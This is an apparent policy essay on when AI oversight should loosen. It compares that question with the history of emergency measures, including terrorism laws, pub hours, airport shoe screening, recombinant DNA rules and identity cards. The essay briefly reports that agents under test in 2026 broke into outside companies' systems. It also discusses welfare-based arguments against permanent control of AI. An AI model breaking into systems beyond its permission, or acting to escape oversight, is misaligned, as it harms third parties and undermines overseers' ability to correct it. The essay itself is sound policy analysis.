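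Whether oversight is worth keeping depends on the numbers. Suppose it loses 5 units of benefit if the model's values are good and prevents a loss of 1,000 if they are bad. With a 1% chance of bad values, oversight prevents an expected loss of 10 and loses about 5, so it is worth keeping. At 0.1%, it prevents an expected loss of only 1 and still loses about 5, so it is not. The benefit lost could also grow as models do more valuable work and human checks delay them. The argument therefore supports loosening oversight eventually, but only if someone can measure the chance of bad values, which brings back the problem of the missing record.

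Askell and colleagues expect the restrictions to loosen as research on alignment and interpretability matures, and say that Anthropic will give Claude more autonomy as trust increases, depending on the type of situation and level of risk. They set no date, error rate or test for loosening the restrictions, and leave the decision to Anthropic's official processes. A company can rewrite a document like this far more easily than a legislature can repeal a law, so Anthropic is unlikely to keep the restrictions once it stops believing they are needed. The greater danger may be that commercial pressure leads it to loosen them too soon.

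*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a condition that outsiders could check. Developers should slow the growth of capabilities so that they have "adequate time" to align and safeguard their models, and third-party evaluators working inside the companies should confirm that they have done so. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He says a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous agents. Current models can teach them much about such agents, which partly answers the worry that a slowdown would stop evidence from accumulating.

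In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a complete stop or pause as infeasible and undesirable, and proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves AI. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next, and that the proposed law would require 60 to 90 days. Each wait ends on a known day, and nobody has to judge the model safe first. But the duty to wait would continue for every later model unless the law also provided for its own expiry.

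### Controls meant to last for ever

On 30 November 2026, the UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He gave no condition under which this would stop applying. The day before, his advisers at the AI Security Institute had written to him that no known method ensures that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026).

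The institute's warning is a good reason for control now, but it would no longer apply if researchers found such a method. Burnham's case for permanence rests on his other claim, that elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future. Better engineering would not weaken that claim. A government could still drop individual controls while following this principle, since a minister can stay in charge of a benefits system without approving every payment.

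Some philosophers argue that permanent control could wrong AI systems. *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, 2020) says that people should not design an AI with human-like moral standing to be too ready to sacrifice itself, or unable to develop values of its own. *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims, 2025) points out that safety measures such as confinement, surveillance and alteration would raise serious ethical questions if used on humans. It finds a moderately strong tension between protecting people from AI and protecting AI systems, and recommends measures that do both where possible.

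On this view, control should loosen if a system turns out to have interests that the control harms. But Askell and colleagues, who call Claude's moral status "deeply uncertain", note that some questions about AI sentience may never be fully resolved. They concede that Anthropic may be imposing controls it would regret if it could verify Claude's trustworthiness. Yet even a being with full moral standing might have no right to be free of every check. Judges are subject to appeal and bankers to audit throughout their careers. The moral argument against altering a system's values or confining it is therefore much stronger than the argument against logging its payments.

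Matthew Barnett worries about permanence for the opposite reason, that it would harm people. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), he argued that a pause intended to be temporary could continue indefinitely. As chips and algorithms improved, more people would be able to train dangerous models, so governments would need increasingly strict enforcement, eventually worldwide. Jeffrey Heninger, in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023), used regulatory history to argue that bans or crushing regulation can halt one industry while the rest of society keeps progressing. If so, a long halt to AI would not require a global police state, which makes it more plausible and less frightening than in Barnett's account.

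The blame asymmetry supports Barnett, because an official who ended a pause would be blamed for whatever followed. The airlines' experience counts against him, since regulators relaxed a strict rule when a powerful industry wanted the change and there was an agreed standard, the engine shutdown rate. AI developers are also a powerful industry, but there is no agreed equivalent of that standard for AI.

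| Position | What would loosen control | How anyone could tell |
|---|---|---|
| **Askell and colleagues** | Enough trust in a model's values and judgement | Anthropic would decide, with no published test |
| **Amodei, on pacing** | Safety work catches up with capabilities | Outside evaluators would confirm it, but "adequate" has no number |
| **Amodei, on speed limits** | A set number of days passes | A calendar |
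| **Burnham** | Nothing | No test needed |
| **Long, Sebo and Sims** | Control harms a system that has moral standing | No agreed test exists |
| **Barnett** | He opposes an indefinite pause from the start | Not applicable |

The waiting period has the clearest condition for ending but the least connection to safety, because 14 days may pass without anyone learning anything. Vague conditions may also be common because people write rules in a hurry. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) expects much AI policy to come from a series of urgent problems, which would leave legislators little time to decide how a control should end.

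### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

The disagreement became public on 25 November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. People who hold this view would release a control once the system has a better record than humans. They argue that people should drive far less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, and that refusing to hand over other decisions would be just as irrational as refusing to drive less.

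Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei denied wanting one and called the suggestion absurd. He opposes AI governing society but often favours having it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug. In his view, neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up legitimate government or self-determination. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

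Williams (2026) disputes Amodei's denial in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, arguing that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, told a Harvard audience that people in the industry think AI will inevitably take over, whether or not they think that is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects that even a benevolent AI ruler would leave little room for self-determination, an objection that no safety record could answer.

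Amodei's distinction is useful because we can measure the error rate of a task but not of a society's right to govern itself. But the boundary can move without anyone deciding to move it. A benefits agency might let agents settle small claims, then larger ones, then appeals, with each step passing a fair statistical test. Software would then make most of the decisions that citizens experience as government, though no legislature had voted for that. Going back would also be hard. Regulators could shorten an airline's diversion limit at once because the nearer airports were still there, but an agency that had dismissed its claims officers would have to hire and train new ones.

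## Emergency measures that outlived their purpose

Governments that adopt controls during a war or after an attack often promise to drop them once the danger has passed. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that when people demand action in a crisis, the state takes on new powers and afterwards gives up many of them, but not all. Each crisis therefore leaves the state with more power than it had before. Higgs called this a ratchet.

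Higgs's explanation has two main parts. Governments hide the cost of what they do in a crisis, for instance by conscripting soldiers instead of raising taxes to pay them properly. People also get used to the new powers and stop objecting. According to Econlib's *Government Growth*, wartime powers tended to survive in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War.

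### What would refute the ratchet

A useful version of the thesis is that crises leave governments with powers they would not otherwise have acquired. It would be wrong if governments usually gave up nearly all their emergency powers within, say, ten years of a crisis, or if countries that avoided a crisis acquired the same powers anyway. A weaker version, that every crisis leaves some trace, is less useful because a single forgotten regulation would confirm it.

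The economist Tyler Cowen offers evidence of the latter kind in a passage quoted by Econlib (2014). Sweden avoided both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet it has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Many other Western governments were already growing before 1914. Sweden is an imperfect test because it mobilised troops and rationed food during the Second World War despite being neutral. Still, its history suggests that much of the growth in government spending can be explained without crises.

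Higgs replies that spending is the wrong measure. *Delineating the Dead Hand of the Past*, a review of his book, reports his view that the essence of government is "coercive power", which rarely corresponds to the government's size. For example, a law that allows detention without charge costs very little. But there is no easily retrieved set of numbers for changes in power, as Higgs says in a passage quoted by Liberty and Responsibility (2013). His reply is reasonable, but it makes the thesis hard to test with national statistics.

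Researchers can instead follow individual powers from the crisis onwards, as the table does for five measures. All five lasted a long time or led to lasting laws, so they are evidence of how emergency measures survive but not of how often they do.

| Measure | Trigger | Stated duration | What kept it alive | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain's Prevention of Terrorism Act** | Pub bombings in Birmingham, 1974 | Six months unless renewed | Regular renewals and further attacks | A permanent law replaced it in 2000. |
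| **France's state of emergency** | Attacks in and around Paris, 2015 | 12 days unless parliament extended it | Six extensions and further attacks | It ended in 2017, after much of it had passed into ordinary law. |
| **US emergency over Iran** | Seizure of the US embassy in Tehran, 1979 | One year unless renewed | A yearly notice from the president | It is still in force. |
| **British pub hours** | Drinking among war workers, 1914–15 | The war and a limited period afterwards | A permanent law of 1921 | Parliament relaxed the hours in 1988 and again from 2005. |
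| **Shoe removal at US airports** | Attempted shoe bombing, 2001 | None | A small cost per passenger and fear of blame | The government ended it in 2025. |

### Terrorism laws in Britain and France

The Birmingham bombs killed 21 people on 21 November 1974, and Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act eight days later. The act let police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge and let the authorities exclude people from Britain, according to the Quill Project's *Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Bill*. The home secretary, Roy Jenkins, himself called the powers draconian. Parliament kept renewing them and passed new versions of the act in 1976, 1984 and 1989.

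It is not obvious when the temporary law became permanent. The Quill Project dates the change to 1988, when the government introduced the last version of the law. That version had no final expiry date, but its powers still lapsed each year unless Parliament approved an order to continue them. The *Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1989 (Continuance) Order 2000* continued them for the last time, from March 2000. The Terrorism Act 2000 then removed the yearly renewal requirement for most of these powers and extended them to domestic terrorism unconnected with Northern Ireland.

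The danger lasted for most of those 26 years. The Irish Republican Army (IRA) bombed the Conservative Party conference in Brighton in 1984 and the centre of Manchester in 1996. The case for entrenchment is stronger after 1998, because Parliament made the powers permanent two years after the Good Friday Agreement largely ended the conflict. Ministers pointed to other terrorist threats, and a 1996 inquiry by the judge Lord Lloyd had recommended a permanent law even if peace lasted. Ministers may have identified a real need or been looking for a new reason to keep familiar powers.

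The fact that a danger continues also doesn't show that a particular power reduces it. Police never charged most of the people they detained under the act, which could mean that they were disrupting plots they couldn't prove or that they were detaining the wrong people. Parliament's yearly votes did lead to one clear reduction in the act's powers, when the government let the power to exclude people lapse in 1998 but kept the power to detain them.

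In France, the attacks of 13 November 2015 killed 130 people. The government declared a state of emergency that night under a 1955 law that let officials order house arrests and searches without a judge's approval. In early July 2016, a parliamentary inquiry found that the emergency had quickly become less useful. On 14 July, President François Hollande announced that it would end later that month. That evening, a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and parliament then extended the emergency by six months.

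The emergency powers were already in force when the Nice attack took place, so although the attack was clear evidence of danger, it was weak evidence that the powers were the right response. But any politician who voted to end them in the days after the attack would have risked being blamed for the next one.

Parliament replaced the emergency in October 2017 with a law that made milder versions of several emergency powers part of ordinary law. Officials now needed a judge's permission to search a home, for example, and could confine a suspect to a town but no longer to a house. The most disputed powers were due to expire at the end of 2020, but Parliament extended them, then made them permanent in July 2021. The formal emergency lasted two years, so counting only formal emergencies would miss the much longer life of these powers. Terrorists were still carrying out attacks in France, so the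 powers may have been justified, but the original 12-day limit had little influence on how long they lasted.

### The emergency over Iran

On 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran, President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency and froze the Iranian government's assets. Iran released the hostages in January 1981. According to Little (2025), Ronald Reagan still renewed the emergency every year of his presidency, and every president since has done the same.

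The president renews the national emergency with respect to Iran by publishing a short notice. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) gives two reasons for continuing it until November 2027. Relations with Iran "have not yet normalized", and the two countries are still carrying out the agreements that freed the hostages in 1981. Iran Watch's *Notice to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2024) and The American Presidency Project's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2025) reproduce earlier notices that give the same reasons in nearly the same words. In the meantime, the United States attacked Iran, and by November 2026 its forces were blockading the country, according to PBS News' *Iranians feel the pain of the U.S. military blockade* (2026). Because the reasons stayed the same through a war, the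 renewal is probably routine.

On 18 November 2026, the US director of national intelligence told lawmakers that Iranian threats to Americans had "substantially increased", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Threats from Iran Have Increased Substantially, US Intelligence Director Says* (2026). But a separate emergency, declared in 1995 and renewed by the White House in March 2026, already covers such threats. The 1979 emergency now mainly supports the settlement of old claims. That work is real, but Congress could provide for it in an ordinary law, although writing one would take far more effort than publishing another notice to renew the emergency.

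Many other emergencies continue in the same way. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026. Presidents had declared or renewed 47 of them in the previous twelve months, and the status of several others is unclear. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives a total close to 47. Ten of the 47 date from 2001 or earlier. Renewal is such a formality that the 1995 Iran emergency technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the notice came late.

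Congress did not intend this when it passed the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which let it end an emergency by a vote of both chambers without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled such votes unconstitutional in 1983 (Diamond 2026, *One Emergency After Another*). A president can now extend an emergency past the one-year limit unless two-thirds of both chambers vote to override a veto.

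Some presidents have given up these powers. According to the Brennan Center's list, the emergency over South Africa lasted from 1985 to 1991, when the country was dismantling apartheid, and the one over Liberia lasted from 2004 to 2015, more than a decade after its civil war ended. American companies and the two foreign governments also stood to gain from the end of sanctions. Yearly renewal therefore doesn't make a measure permanent if conditions clearly improve and somebody asks for the change.

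### Pub hours and the munitions factories

Before the First World War, a London pub could open from five in the morning until half past midnight. In 1915, the government feared that drinking was slowing shell production, so Parliament set up a board to control alcohol sales around factories, ports and camps. The board cut opening hours in most of the country to about five and a half a day, with a long break in the afternoon.

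The original need for the restrictions ended with the war, but drunkenness had fallen while they were in force. Convictions for it in England and Wales dropped from about 189,000 in 1913 to 29,000 in 1918. Beer had also become weaker and more expensive, and millions of men were away in the forces, so the shorter hours didn't cause the whole decline. Still, many legislators didn't want to risk losing the improvement. The Licensing Act 1921 allowed pubs to open for eight hours a day, or nine in London, and kept the afternoon break.

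This was a compromise between the wartime hours and the old ones, roughly the partial retreat that Higgs's thesis predicts. It survived for decades partly because the harm it did was hard to notice. A drinker who found the pub shut at three o'clock lost little, and people who had grown up with the break took it for granted. Some publicans also preferred a shorter working day.

Scotland relaxed its hours in 1976, which gave the rest of Britain a nearby comparison. England and Wales allowed pubs to open all afternoon in 1988 and abolished the standard closing time in 2005. A 2008 Home Office review found no overall rise in alcohol-related crime after the 2005 change, although more of it took place between three and six in the morning. The afternoon closure had outlasted the war by about seventy years. Protecting the supply of shells could no longer justify it, though it might still have been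 good health policy, since shorter hours can reduce drinking.

### Shoes at the airport

In December 2001, Richard Reid tried to detonate explosives hidden in his shoes on a flight from Paris to Miami. American screeners soon began asking passengers to take off their shoes, and the Transportation Security Administration made this a formal requirement in 2006, according to Travel Weekly's *It's official*. The rule ended on 8 July 2025. Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, credited new technology and several layers of screening (Michigan Public's *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025)).

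A terrorist could still hide explosives in a shoe, but the TSA had gained other ways to find them. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Noem cited a pilot programme as evidence that the agency's equipment was adequate and said officers could still ask some passengers to remove their shoes. If American airports received suitable scanners only in the last few years, the rule outlived its purpose by a few years rather than two decades.

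Two pieces of evidence suggest that the TSA could have dropped the shoe rule sooner. Members of its PreCheck programme had kept their shoes on since 2013, according to Axios' *TSA's shoe removal rule gets the boot* (2025), but they undergo background checks, so their record doesn't show how risky it would be to exempt everyone. Many other countries had already dropped the rule for ordinary passengers as their screening equipment improved, which is better evidence.

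Making passengers take off their shoes wasted little of each traveller's time but a lot in total. If it delayed each of 600 million passengers a year by 20 seconds, it would waste 3.3 million hours annually. Hardly anyone would organise a campaign over 20 seconds, and the frequent flyers most likely to complain could pay for an exemption. But the official who ended the rule would be blamed for the next shoe bomb. The government ended it while expecting crowds for the 2026 World Cup and the 2028 Olympics, which gave it an unusual reason to care about queues.

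### Which cases resemble the oversight of AI agents

A legal requirement that people approve agents' actions would be much like the shoe rule. One alarming incident could lead to it, each approval would take only seconds, and officials would have the same reason to fear dropping it. If a law had required Claude Code's approval prompts, Anthropic's test of them might have led only to a request for a pilot programme.

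The laws on frontier developers have a more visible cost. Britain's terrorism powers fell mainly on Irish people and France's mainly on Muslims, and neither group had much influence over the votes to renew them. The largest AI developers, by contrast, know what a reporting duty costs them and can afford to lobby against it. A shutdown order of the kind proposed in California would cost its target so much revenue each day that the company would almost certainly fight any extension, so the order is less likely than the Iran emergency to continue through inattention.

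The French case is the best guide to what could happen to the White House Accord. Congress could later write the Accord's audits into law, as France's parliament did with its emergency powers. Measures that weaken oversight could also last. If Congress passed the draft Great American AI Act, it could repeatedly extend the Act's three-year bar on enforcing some state laws until it agreed on a permanent federal standard.

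The comparison is weakest on the speed of change. Explosives could still be hidden in a shoe in 2025, as they could in 2001, and pubs sold much the same drinks in 1988 as in 1921. AI agents change much faster. A check designed for the agents of 2026 could stop working within two years, the length of the French emergency, and legislators might then notice that it was outdated much sooner than they did with pub hours.

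Rapid change could also make a bad rule easier to renew. New models bring new dangers, so a legislature reviewing its rules in 2030 will probably have a recent incident to discuss, as France's parliament did after the Nice attack. If it asks only whether AI agents are still dangerous, the answer may be yes for decades, and it will keep every rule. It could reach a different result if it asked whether New York's 72-hour reports had helped officials contain any incidents, and whether automatic alerts would have worked better.

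## Emergency measures that were dismantled

Governments have also dropped controls they adopted in alarm, sometimes within a few years and against the wishes of the people who ran them. The controls on recombinant DNA research most resemble AI oversight, because scientists asked for them before the technology had hurt anyone.

### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into the bacterium *E. coli*. The biologist Robert Pollack objected that *E. coli* lives in the human gut and might spread a cancer-causing gene, as Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Mertz dropped the experiment. In 1974 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences asked scientists to postpone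 certain experiments, and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, to write guidelines.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research under safety precautions matched to each experiment's apparent risk. According to Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), only four or five people voted against the final statement, and a new NIH advisory committee adopted it as interim rules the next day. Fredrickson, who became NIH's director in 1975, issued the full guidelines in June 1976. They set out four levels of containment, the strictest of which required airlocks and protective clothing, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The guidelines bound only federally funded scientists,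 but most companies complied voluntarily.

Fredrickson admitted in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the guidelines needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who drafted them had consulted too few experts on infection, who knew how unlikely the usual laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, was to cause an epidemic. But the 1976 text contained no procedure for changing it, and the rules stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. Critics used the lack of a procedure to contest how NIH made each change. The environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to stop all the research. Another lawsuit tried to block an experiment designed to measure the risk, but a court rejected that suit in March 1978.

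The revised guidelines took effect in January 1979. They exempted many experiments, relaxed containment for others, and included a procedure for further changing or even abolishing the rules. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) records that NIH eased the rules for K-12, the host in about 80% of studies, in January 1980 and exempted K-12 research in July 1981. That year David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, and Allan Campbell proposed making the remaining guidelines voluntary. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the committee member LeRoy Walters estimates that the controls delayed the research by two or three years at most.

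NIH relaxed the rules after experiments under them had caused no known harm. Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, argues that the controls ended because governments, companies and scientists wanted them to, and that nobody had resolved the technical problems. This has some support from transcripts of a planning meeting for the risk experiment, in which one participant said, "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology", according to Grist. Commercial interests may well explain why NIH moved so fast. But laboratories went on to do far more experiments with little containment, and three decades of research produced no accidental epidemic. That is better evidence that relaxing the rules was safe than the clean record of the 1970s, when containment might have been preventing harm.

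The committee itself lasted much longer because it took on the new task of reviewing individual human gene therapy trials. NIH's director proposed abolishing it in 1996, but scientific groups objected, and it stayed on as an adviser while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made the decisions. After Jesse Gelsinger died in a trial in 1999, NIH moved the committee's review to an earlier stage, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014).

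NIH ended case-by-case review of gene therapy trials because it duplicated the FDA's work and gene therapy no longer seemed to need special oversight (NIH, 2019). Some ethicists wanted to keep a public forum for discussing trials, and other critics doubted that local committees had enough expertise. NIH renamed the review committee, broadened its subject, and later closed it, according to the Center for Genetics and Society.

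The local biosafety committees survive. Universities and other institutions run them to review their own researchers' work. Most of the biosafety professionals who commented on NIH's 2018 proposal wanted the committees to keep reviewing gene therapy. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace the guidelines with a policy on all biohazards that would strengthen the committees while reducing paperwork for low-risk research. Biosafety professionals defend the committees, but the committees also do work that is still needed, because laboratories handle dangerous microbes even when no one has altered their DNA.

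### Identity cards in Britain

Parliament introduced identity cards in September 1939 for wartime security, and the government also used them for conscription and rationing. After the war, ministers kept finding new reasons to keep them, first arguing that deserters would have to surrender because they could not get food without a card. Egan (2014) points out in *Harry Willcock* that the cards were easy to forge and that the expected crowds of starving deserters never appeared. By May 1950 the minister responsible, Aneurin Bevan, was telling Parliament that the cards had six uses, including the health service and family allowances (Hansard, 1950).

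In December 1950 a policeman stopped Harry Willcock for speeding and asked for his identity card. Willcock refused to show it. Seven judges ruled against him in *Clarence Henry Willcock v Muckle* in June 1951, because the government had never issued the order needed to end the 1939 act. But the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Goddard, called routine demands for the card "wholly unreasonable" and said the police were using a security law for other purposes. Within a week, London's police were told to demand cards only when absolutely necessary (Hansard, 1951).

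The Labour government was still defending identity cards in August 1951. The Conservatives took office in October and abolished the cards in February 1952, more than six years after the war ended, saying this would save about £500,000 and 1,500 staff (Hansard, 1952). The health service kept the cards' numbers, and maintaining its own register cost about £150,000 a year (Hansard, 1952). A Labour government brought identity cards back under a 2006 act, which its successor repealed in 2010.

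### Wartime price controls in the United States

In January 1942 Congress gave the Office of Price Administration legal power to cap prices, to keep wartime shortages from causing rapid inflation. Manufacturers, meatpackers and farmers wanted the controls to end with the war. Unions and consumer groups wanted to keep them during the return to peacetime production, and polls showed wide public support.

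At the end of June 1946 President Harry Truman vetoed an extension of price controls that he considered too weak, and the controls lapsed for nearly four weeks. Consumer prices rose by about 6% in July. Congress restored the controls in a weaker form, but when the limits on meat prices returned, farmers held back their cattle and butchers ran out of meat. Truman freed meat prices in October. Days after his party lost both houses of Congress in November, he ended the other controls, except those on rent, sugar and rice. The government brought price controls back in 1951, during the Korean War.

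The jump in prices was evidence that the controls were still holding prices down, so their removal does not show that they were no longer needed. Voters cared more about empty butchers' shops than about the inflation figures, even though farmers had caused the shortage partly by waiting for higher prices.

### Airline regulation

Congress began regulating US airlines in 1938 to protect a young industry from ruinous competition. This was not a wartime measure, but it is included here because ending it was a clear defeat for well-organised beneficiaries. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly each route between states and what they could charge. In forty years it admitted no new company to the group of major national airlines.

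The board had no power over flights within a single state, and critics pointed out that Pacific Southwest Airlines in California and Southwest in Texas charged far less than regulated airlines did for similar distances. Economists had written about California's low fares since 1965, but the fares became a national issue only when Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings in 1975. Most of the large airlines and their unions opposed deregulation, but United, the largest, supported it because the board had limited its growth.

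President Jimmy Carter made the economist Alfred Kahn chairman of the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1977. Kahn approved discount fares and new routes, so the airlines had already lost some of the protection they were defending when Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978. The board closed at the start of 1985. The government kept regulating safety and kept a subsidy for flights to small towns, which Congress had originally authorized for ten years and later made permanent.

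### Contact-tracing apps

In 2020 many governments released phone apps that recorded which other phones had been nearby, so they could warn people who had been close to someone with Covid-19. Privacy campaigners feared that the surveillance would outlast the pandemic. Most of the apps were gone within about three years. Australia closed its app in August 2022, England and Wales closed theirs in April 2023, and Germany suspended its app that June.

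Australia's Covid contact-tracing app found only 17 contacts that human tracers had missed. Researchers estimated that the app in England and Wales prevented hundreds of thousands of infections in late 2020. But in July 2021 it sent more than 600,000 alerts in one week, and employers complained about missing staff. Vaccines later made tracing less useful. Few people resisted closing the apps, because hardly anyone's income depended on them and they ran on phones people already owned. Many apps used a system from Apple and Google that kept contact records on the phone and deleted them after two weeks, so governments had no central database to use for other purposes.

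Norway and Singapore collected more data centrally. Norway's health institute suspended its app and deleted the data in June 2020, two months after the launch, because the data protection regulator objected. Singapore had said it would use the data only for tracing, but in January 2021 it acknowledged that the police could use the data in criminal investigations. Parliament then limited police use to serious crimes. When the programme ended in 2023, the government deleted the data except for records from a murder case.

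### Five conditions

All five controls left something behind, as Higgs's ratchet predicts, but governments gave up most of the original powers. Five conditions recur across these cases, though only the identity cards clearly met all of them.

| | Evidence against the control | Visible cost | Someone willing to act | Divided or weak beneficiaries | Little sunk equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
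| **DNA rules** | Experiments under the rules caused no known harm. | Delayed research | NIH's director | Yes. Scientists wanted to be free of the strictest rules. | No. Institutions had built secure laboratories. |
| **Identity cards** | Deserters did not surrender. | Police demands and staff costs | Critical judges, then a new government | Yes. Mainly government departments gained. | Yes. Paper cards and a register. |
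| **Price controls** | Little. Prices jumped when the controls lapsed. | Empty butchers' shops | Truman, under pressure | Yes. Consumers were numerous but loosely organised. | Yes. Mostly offices and paperwork. |
| **Airline regulation** | Unregulated airlines charged less. | High fares, once people could compare them | Kennedy and Kahn | Partly. United broke ranks. | No. Airlines had built fleets around their routes. |
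| **Tracing apps** | Mixed. Some apps found few cases. | Mass alerts to isolate | Health ministries and a Norwegian regulator | Yes. Almost nobody earned money from them. | Yes. Mostly software. |

Evidence against a control was neither necessary nor sufficient to end it. Price controls ended without much evidence against them, while airline regulation survived for 13 years after economists began writing about California's fares. Such evidence is most useful to an official who already wants a change, as Kahn did.

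A visible cost seems more important in getting a measure dismantled. The airport shoe rule lacked one, and it lasted for years after other countries had shown they could do without it. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports has a visible cost and needs little special equipment, but it has survived since 1972 because officials had little reason to raise it.

Somebody has to end a control, so every case will include an official who was willing to do it. It is more informative to ask what made that official willing. In Britain, the evidence about identity cards hardly changed between August 1951 and February 1952, but the government did. The court had embarrassed ministers without forcing them to act, and the new government had no record of defending the cards.

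Reform is easier when the beneficiaries of regulation are divided, but it can succeed even when they are united. In 1980 Congress deregulated trucking even though the main truckers' association and the Teamsters union both fought the change. Regulators had already started to let in more competitors, as Kahn had done with airlines.

Past spending on equipment is a weaker reason to keep a measure if the owners can use the equipment for something else. Secure laboratories could handle other dangerous microbes, and airlines could move their aircraft to new routes, but the interception systems in American telephone networks have no other use.

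### The problem of choosing successes

This section includes these five controls because they ended, so any pattern among them is weak evidence of why controls end. Suppose all five had a visible drawback. If 90% of all controls have one, five picked at random would all have one 59% of the time (0.9^5), so the pattern would mean little. If only 30% do, the chance is about 0.2% (0.3^5), and the pattern would be striking. We can't tell which percentage is closer to the truth because nobody has counted how many surviving controls have visible drawbacks. With five cases and five conditions, it is also easy to find a pattern by chance.

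Comparisons within a single case avoid part of this problem, because they include a time or place in which the control survived. NIH's guidelines barely changed until they had a revision procedure, then changed repeatedly. British ministers kept the cards until a new government took office. The federal government controlled the fares of interstate airlines but not those of airlines that flew only within California. Other things changed too (for example, safe experiments had accumulated by 1979), but these comparisons are still stronger evidence than a list of features that five successes share.

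### Which conditions agent oversight has

Developers collected evidence against approval prompts for coding agents while the prompts were still in use. But the evidence supports keeping controls on the most capable models. Contained DNA experiments produced no known accident, whereas agents under test in 2026 broke into outside companies' systems. Regulators who followed the DNA example would therefore keep strict containment for now and relax it first for the kinds of agent with the best record, as NIH did with E. coli K-12.

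Developers can see the cost of audits and reporting, and they disagree among themselves about which rules they want. Few professional auditors exist so far, and most of the monitoring equipment is new or not yet built. These conditions make early AI rules easier to remove in 2026 than they may be in 2036. Licensed verifiers could become a profession that, like the local biosafety committees, outlasts the central regime and defends its own part of it.

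The largest difference is in who can loosen the rules. Congress never passed any of the dozen or so bills on recombinant DNA introduced between 1976 and 1979, so NIH could exempt K-12 research by publishing a notice. New York, California and Illinois have put their AI rules into statutes. An official convinced that a class of agents was safe could not exempt it from New York's reporting duty, because that would normally take a vote of the legislature. Yet guidelines alone do not ensure prompt revision. Without a revision procedure, NIH's stayed almost unchanged for about two years after they clearly needed revision.

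## Expiry dates, reviews and how long public bodies last

Cases such as identity cards and the airport shoe rule can help explain why a control ended, but not how often controls end. Finding that out requires counting every agency or programme in some group, including the forgotten ones. Political scientists have made several such counts of the US federal government, and the two best known seem to contradict each other.

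### Two counts of government agencies

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman found that of the 175 federal organisations he listed from 1923, 148 (85%) still existed in 1973. At a constant rate, about one in 300 would have ended each year.

In "The Politics of Agency Termination" (2002), David Lewis found that 62% of the federal agencies created after 1946 had ended by 1997. If the government created them at an even pace, nearly 5% of the surviving agencies ended each year, more than ten times Kaufman's rate.

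Much of the gap comes from which agencies each man counted. Kaufman's organisations had already lasted until 1923, and some were more than a century old. He also compared only two dates, so he missed any organisation that the government created after 1923 and closed before 1973, such as the Office of Price Administration. Lewis followed agencies from their creation, so he included those that closed early. Suppose a government creates 100 agencies, closes 50 within five years and keeps the rest for good. Someone who starts counting in the sixth year will see no closures, even though half of the original agencies have gone.

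Estimates of how long agencies last also depend on what counts as an ending. Kaufman treated an organisation as alive if it kept a recognisable identity, even under a new name or in a different department. Lewis's total of terminated agencies includes those whose work passed to a successor. The US Immigration and Naturalization Service ended in this way in 2003, when the government divided its work, including passport checks, among three new agencies. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its priorities, which could count as either survival or replacement.

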